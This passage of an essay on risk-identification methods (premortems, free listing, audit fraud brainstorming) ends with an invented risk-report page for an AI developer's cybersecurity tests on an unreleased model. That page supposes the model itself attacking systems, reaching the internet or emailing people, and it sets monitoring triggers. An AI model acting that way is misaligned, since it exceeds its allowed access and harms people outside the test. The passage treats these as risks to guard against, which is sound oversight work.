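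| Naming causes in the residual category | "All other problems" gets too little weight | Weight given to causes of a fault, not hazards found |
| Imagining that failure has happened | Overconfidence and reluctance to criticise | Project risks found, compared with brainstorming |
| Fraud brainstorming | One auditor knows too little | Fraud risks found, compared with individuals |
| Separate teams, different methods | Shared blind spots | Hazards found, though the people differed as well as the methods |
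| Outside participants | Shared assumptions about what a project affects | Advice and single cases |
| Categories from past incidents | Assessors forget or never knew of them | Opinions and self-ratings |

### Write first, look later

The fullest practical record of free listing comes from EFCOG, an association of US Department of Energy contractors. Its *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* (2017) analyses 39 sessions at the Savannah River Site, a nuclear site in South Carolina. A leader describes the project and asks the team to imagine that it has failed badly. Each person then gets a blank sheet and writes down what went wrong. Nobody may talk during this stage, which lasts up to 20 minutes, so the most vocal people can't set the direction for everyone else. They then take turns reading out one risk at a time until they have no more.

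The sessions took about three hours, including time to plan a response to each risk, and produced an average of 32 risks. Later, the teams went through their projects activity by activity, often with lists of standard risk topics. Of the 425 risks that reached the projects' risk registers, 313 (74%) came from the sessions and 112 from the later reviews.

The blank sheet always came first, so the reviewers could later add only the risks it had missed, and by then they also knew more about the project. These figures therefore don't show that a blank sheet is nearly three times as productive as a list. The 112 later risks included about the same proportion of serious ones as the first 313, so a team that relied on free listing alone would have missed some serious risks.

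Many risks also seem to have disappeared between the wall chart and the register. Project sessions produced 34 risks on average, but only about 16 per project reached the registers, if those registers belong to the 19 projects whose risks EFCOG graded. Teams may have had good reasons, such as merging two similar risks, but a reader who sees only the register can't check.

Free listing may also change how seriously people take a harm. Asare and Wright found that a checklist made auditors rate a real fraud as less likely. Landis, Jerris and Braswell (2008), in *Better Brainstorming*, suggest this happened because people give more weight to their own ideas than to ideas from a list. They advise giving the checklist only to the person leading an audit discussion, so that the team regards the risks it raises as its own. If they are right, one side effect of free listing is that people may underrate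 a listed harm that nobody thought of unaided.

Six people writing lists for 20 minutes use only two hours of staff time, plus the time needed to remove duplicates. A bigger difficulty is that people who completed last year's form already know its headings, which influence what they list. New staff are probably the best people to ask, at least once.

### Filling the residual category

Support theory implies that assessors would give "all other problems" more weight if they first named some of them. But *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* found that having to think of many examples can backfire with people who know little about the subject.

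A form should therefore ask for two or three further harms, not ten. Alternatively, one person could write the harms and a colleague could estimate how likely they are, since the colleague would read the examples without the strain of producing them. This is only a guess from the theory, but it would be easy to test.

A high quota also encourages assessors to pad the list with irrelevant risks. Simon, in *The Effect of an Intentional Strategy and Forming Expectations on Auditors' Identification* (2008), found that auditors who listed more irrelevant fraud risks went on to choose more audit procedures that had nothing to do with the fraud. The prompt that linked warning signs to managers' goals worked better than a quota would, because it increased the number of relevant risks without making the whole list longer. For the library's tool-lending scheme, "Who could gain by misusing this?" may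 therefore be a better question than "What else could go wrong?", although it won't help assessors think of a battery fire, because nobody gains from one.

Simon also had some auditors write down the results they expected from the client before looking for fraud risks, but this didn't make the prompt about goals more effective. Expected accounting results are very different from a list of harms, so the finding is only a slight reason to doubt that writing something down first always helps.

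### Imagining that it has already gone wrong

The sessions at Savannah River combined free listing with what psychologists call prospective hindsight, in which people imagine that a future event has already happened and then explain it. At a premortem, a meeting built around an imagined failure, the library's staff might be told, "It is next March, and the council has shut down tool lending. Why?" Someone who has just ticked every line on a safety form may find it easier to answer "because of the burglaries" than to list burglary as a risk.

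Advocates of the premortem usually quote a figure of 30%, which Collins, in *The premortem*, traces to a 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington. People who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The study didn't assess whether the reasons were any good, but later descriptions treated the result as one about accuracy, and then as one about risk assessment. In 2007 the psychologist Gary Klein, who popularised the premortem, wrote that the technique improves people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes" by 30%. EFCOG's paper later described the finding as an increase of up to 30% in the ability to identify risks.

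A later experiment, reported in Gallop's *How to Catch a Black Swan* (2018), tested risk identification directly by comparing premortems with ordinary brainstorming on a plan to upgrade a piece of technology. Collins gives more detail from a 2016 paper by Gallop and Bischoff on what appears to be the same experiment. Gallop and Bischoff randomly assigned 101 experienced managers and engineers to teams of four to six. Each team had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to replace a torpedo's contact fuse with one that detonates near the target.

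Senior academics scored every risk for creativity and plausibility, and a risk counted as "quality" if it scored above 70 on both. The premortem teams found significantly more quality risks. They also found more of the risks that the planners of the real project had missed. Those missed risks are a good test here because competent people had overlooked them, and an ordinary list of known hazards leaves them out.

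Gallop reports that the premortem was superior in three of the hypothesis tests, so its advantage may not extend to everything the study measured. The other teams brainstormed without a form, so the experiment can't show that a premortem reverses any narrowing caused by a form. In Klein's version, people also write alone before anyone speaks. If the premortem teams did that and the brainstorming teams didn't, writing alone could explain as much of the advantage as imagining the failure does.

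Part of the benefit of a premortem may come from making criticism acceptable. Klein describes a military software project in which a team member who had said little told the others, during a premortem, that the program would run too slowly on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a shortcut to fix this but had been reluctant to mention it. These people had already thought of the problem, and the premortem helped them raise it. A box on a form might not have got them to speak up, particularly if the project manager was going to read it.

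Premortems reduce confidence. In a 2010 experiment that Collins describes, 178 students assessed a plan for locking down a university during a flu epidemic. Imagining that the plan had failed lowered their confidence about twice as much as listing its disadvantages. But in three studies and a pilot with 2,345 people, Gandhi (2021) found that people who imagined failing at something they were about to do became less overconfident but also blamed the imagined failure more on causes outside their control, such as bad luck. They were no more likely to do anything to improve the result. An AI developer's staff might similarly imagine skilled hackers and overlook their own configuration errors. The leader could counter this by requiring at least one cause that the team controls.

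Teams may identify flaws in their own plan and still not change it. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, followed ten teams that were each about to spend a year making a video game. On average, the teams gave 17.8 reasons why the project might fail and 16.7 ways to prevent it. The reasons often included the game being too complex, but few teams made their game simpler.

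### Brainstorming about fraud

Since 2002, American auditors have had to discuss possible fraud as part of each audit, which makes auditing an unusually large trial of required open-ended thinking. The auditing standard responds to auditors' lack of experience with fraud. According to the Journal of Accountancy, most have never come across a material case.

Tina Carpenter tested such discussions in *Audit team brainstorming, fraud risk identification, and fraud risk assessment* (2007). Auditors first worked alone and then met as a team. The teams had fewer ideas overall than their members had produced separately, but more good ideas about fraud, including some that no member had brought to the meeting. They also rated the risk of fraud higher than the individuals had, especially when there was fraud to find. Groups tend to exaggerate whatever their members already believe, but that tendency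 alone should have raised the ratings about as much for honest companies.

According to Landis and colleagues, however, the US audit regulator reported in 2007 that some firms had held the discussion only after planning the audit, some had left out key team members, and some had not held it at all. A firm that holds the discussion after planning can still tick a box marked "brainstorming completed", but by then the discussion can't easily shape the plan. The regulator also found that auditors weren't thorough enough in investigating the risks they had identified. Auditors in a separate study said they did change their plans, so either the samples differed or the auditors remembered their work too favorably.

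Researchers then tried to define what makes a discussion good. A survey described in strategy+business asked 179 partners and other senior staff at five large firms to give an account of a recent session. The researchers drew up 21 good practices and concluded that teamwork was high-quality when a session included at least ten. This means that discussion, the alternative to a checklist, is now judged by a checklist too, and a team could presumably tick ten items without having a new idea.

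### Other teams, outsiders and old incidents

The remedy with the most direct evidence on hazards is to use separate teams. The hospital and software studies show that two groups usually find many hazards that one would miss. A second team costs nearly as much as the first, though a short session without a form may be enough.

Outside participants might question a boundary that everyone on the project takes for granted. EFCOG advises adding a "wild card", an experienced person with no direct connection to the project, and says these people usually challenge the status quo. EFCOG didn't count the risks they contributed. Long experience alone may not be a good reason to choose someone. Emmons and colleagues cite research finding that experience matters much less in identifying risks than people assume, while training and the way people search for information matter more. A developer also has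 to trust outsiders with secrets, which is a real drawback when the secret is how an unreleased model behaves.

Incident records can suggest new headings for a form and help assessors keep risks in proportion. Emmons and colleagues recommend an "outside view", in which assessors look at what happened in comparable past projects before judging their own. Their evidence is a survey of aerospace specialists, 70% of whom had at least 25 years in the industry. The survey measures whether experts like the approach, not whether it helps them find more risks. The method also can't identify harms that have never occurred.

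*Evaluating Digital Creativity Support To Improve Health-and-Safety in a Manufacturing Plant* (Maiden, Zachos and colleagues, 2017) describes a study at a tractor factory near London, where workers had access to a tablet application for 66 working days. When a worker reported a danger, such as a board that slipped and cut somebody's head, the application showed similar risks from a collection of over 9,000 and offered creative hints, including some based on Spider-Man. Workers wrote more novel, useful and complete solutions than they had on the old postcard-sized paper form. But they had found the danger before they saw any hints, so the study does not show whether the application helped them notice more dangers.

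### One page, redrafted

In this invented example, a developer is about to run internal cybersecurity tests on an unreleased model. An ordinary page of its risk report might list one risk, "malicious users carry out a cyberattack", and rate it low. It would include testing among the safeguards and end with "Other risks: none identified". The redraft keeps the required "Other risks" heading but changes what comes before and after it.

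| Part of the page, in order | A careful entry | A rote entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Lists written before anyone sees the headings | Six people, one from outside the company, wrote 31 harms in 20 minutes. One wrote, "The test network may reach the internet." Lists attached. | The team held a brainstorming session. |
| 2. Required heading: cyberattack | (a) By malicious users after release. (b) By the model itself during our tests. Separate ratings and reasons follow. | Last year's paragraph with the new model's name |
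| 3. Everything else, with reasons and an estimate | The model may find an unknown flaw in widely used software, and our notes may leak. Chance that the tests cause a harm not on this page: 4%, because 2 of our last 50 tests did. | Other risks: 1%. None identified. |
| 4. Harms considered and dropped | The model emails real people. Dropped because the test machines can't send email. One engineer disagrees. | Meteorite strike. Not credible. |
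| 5. When to reopen the page | A test machine contacts any outside address. The network team stops the test until the authors have revised this page. | The authors will review the page as appropriate. |

The order in the first two rows is easy to fake. A team in a hurry can fill in the headings first, then write six "free" lists that match them. Attaching the original lists makes this harder, because a reader can check the dates and see whether any entry falls outside the headings. If none does, the team may have written the lists afterwards or may have had nothing to add.

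Software can easily detect text copied under a required heading, but it is hard to judge whether the copying is acceptable, because a developer that has changed nothing relevant should be able to reuse a paragraph. It would help to require developers to say what is different about this model or test, even if their answer is that nothing is.

Somebody can later check the estimate in the third row. If the developer writes 1% for every test, it should expect one surprise in 100 tests. Assuming the tests are independent, three or more surprises in the next 50 would happen only about 1.4% of the time, so a regulator who saw three could reasonably conclude that 1% was too low. But a developer could copy 4% from page to page and pass the same check without considering any new harm. The estimate keeps the residual category from looking negligible, but readers need the named harms and the reasons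 to tell whether anyone has thought about what the category might contain.

The record of dropped harms will probably meet the most resistance. If an accident follows, the record may be evidence that the company foresaw it, so its lawyers may advise staff to leave the row empty or fill it with absurd harms such as meteorite strikes. Sending the record to the regulator in confidence would reduce this problem, but a court might still obtain a copy. The regulator could also ask for the most serious harm the team dropped and the best argument for keeping it, which would make an absurd answer harder to give.

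A good trigger for revision names an event that staff can observe, somebody who must act on it and what stops in the meantime. The event also has to come early. A trigger such as "confirmed loss of control" may come too late to prevent the harm. "Any unexpected contact between test machines" might have prompted OpenAI's staff to reopen the page in May 2026, when they reportedly noticed unusual communications two months before the Hugging Face breach. But such a sensitive trigger would also go off many times for harmless reasons, and after repeated false alarms staff will be tempted to write "reviewed, no change" without reading the page.
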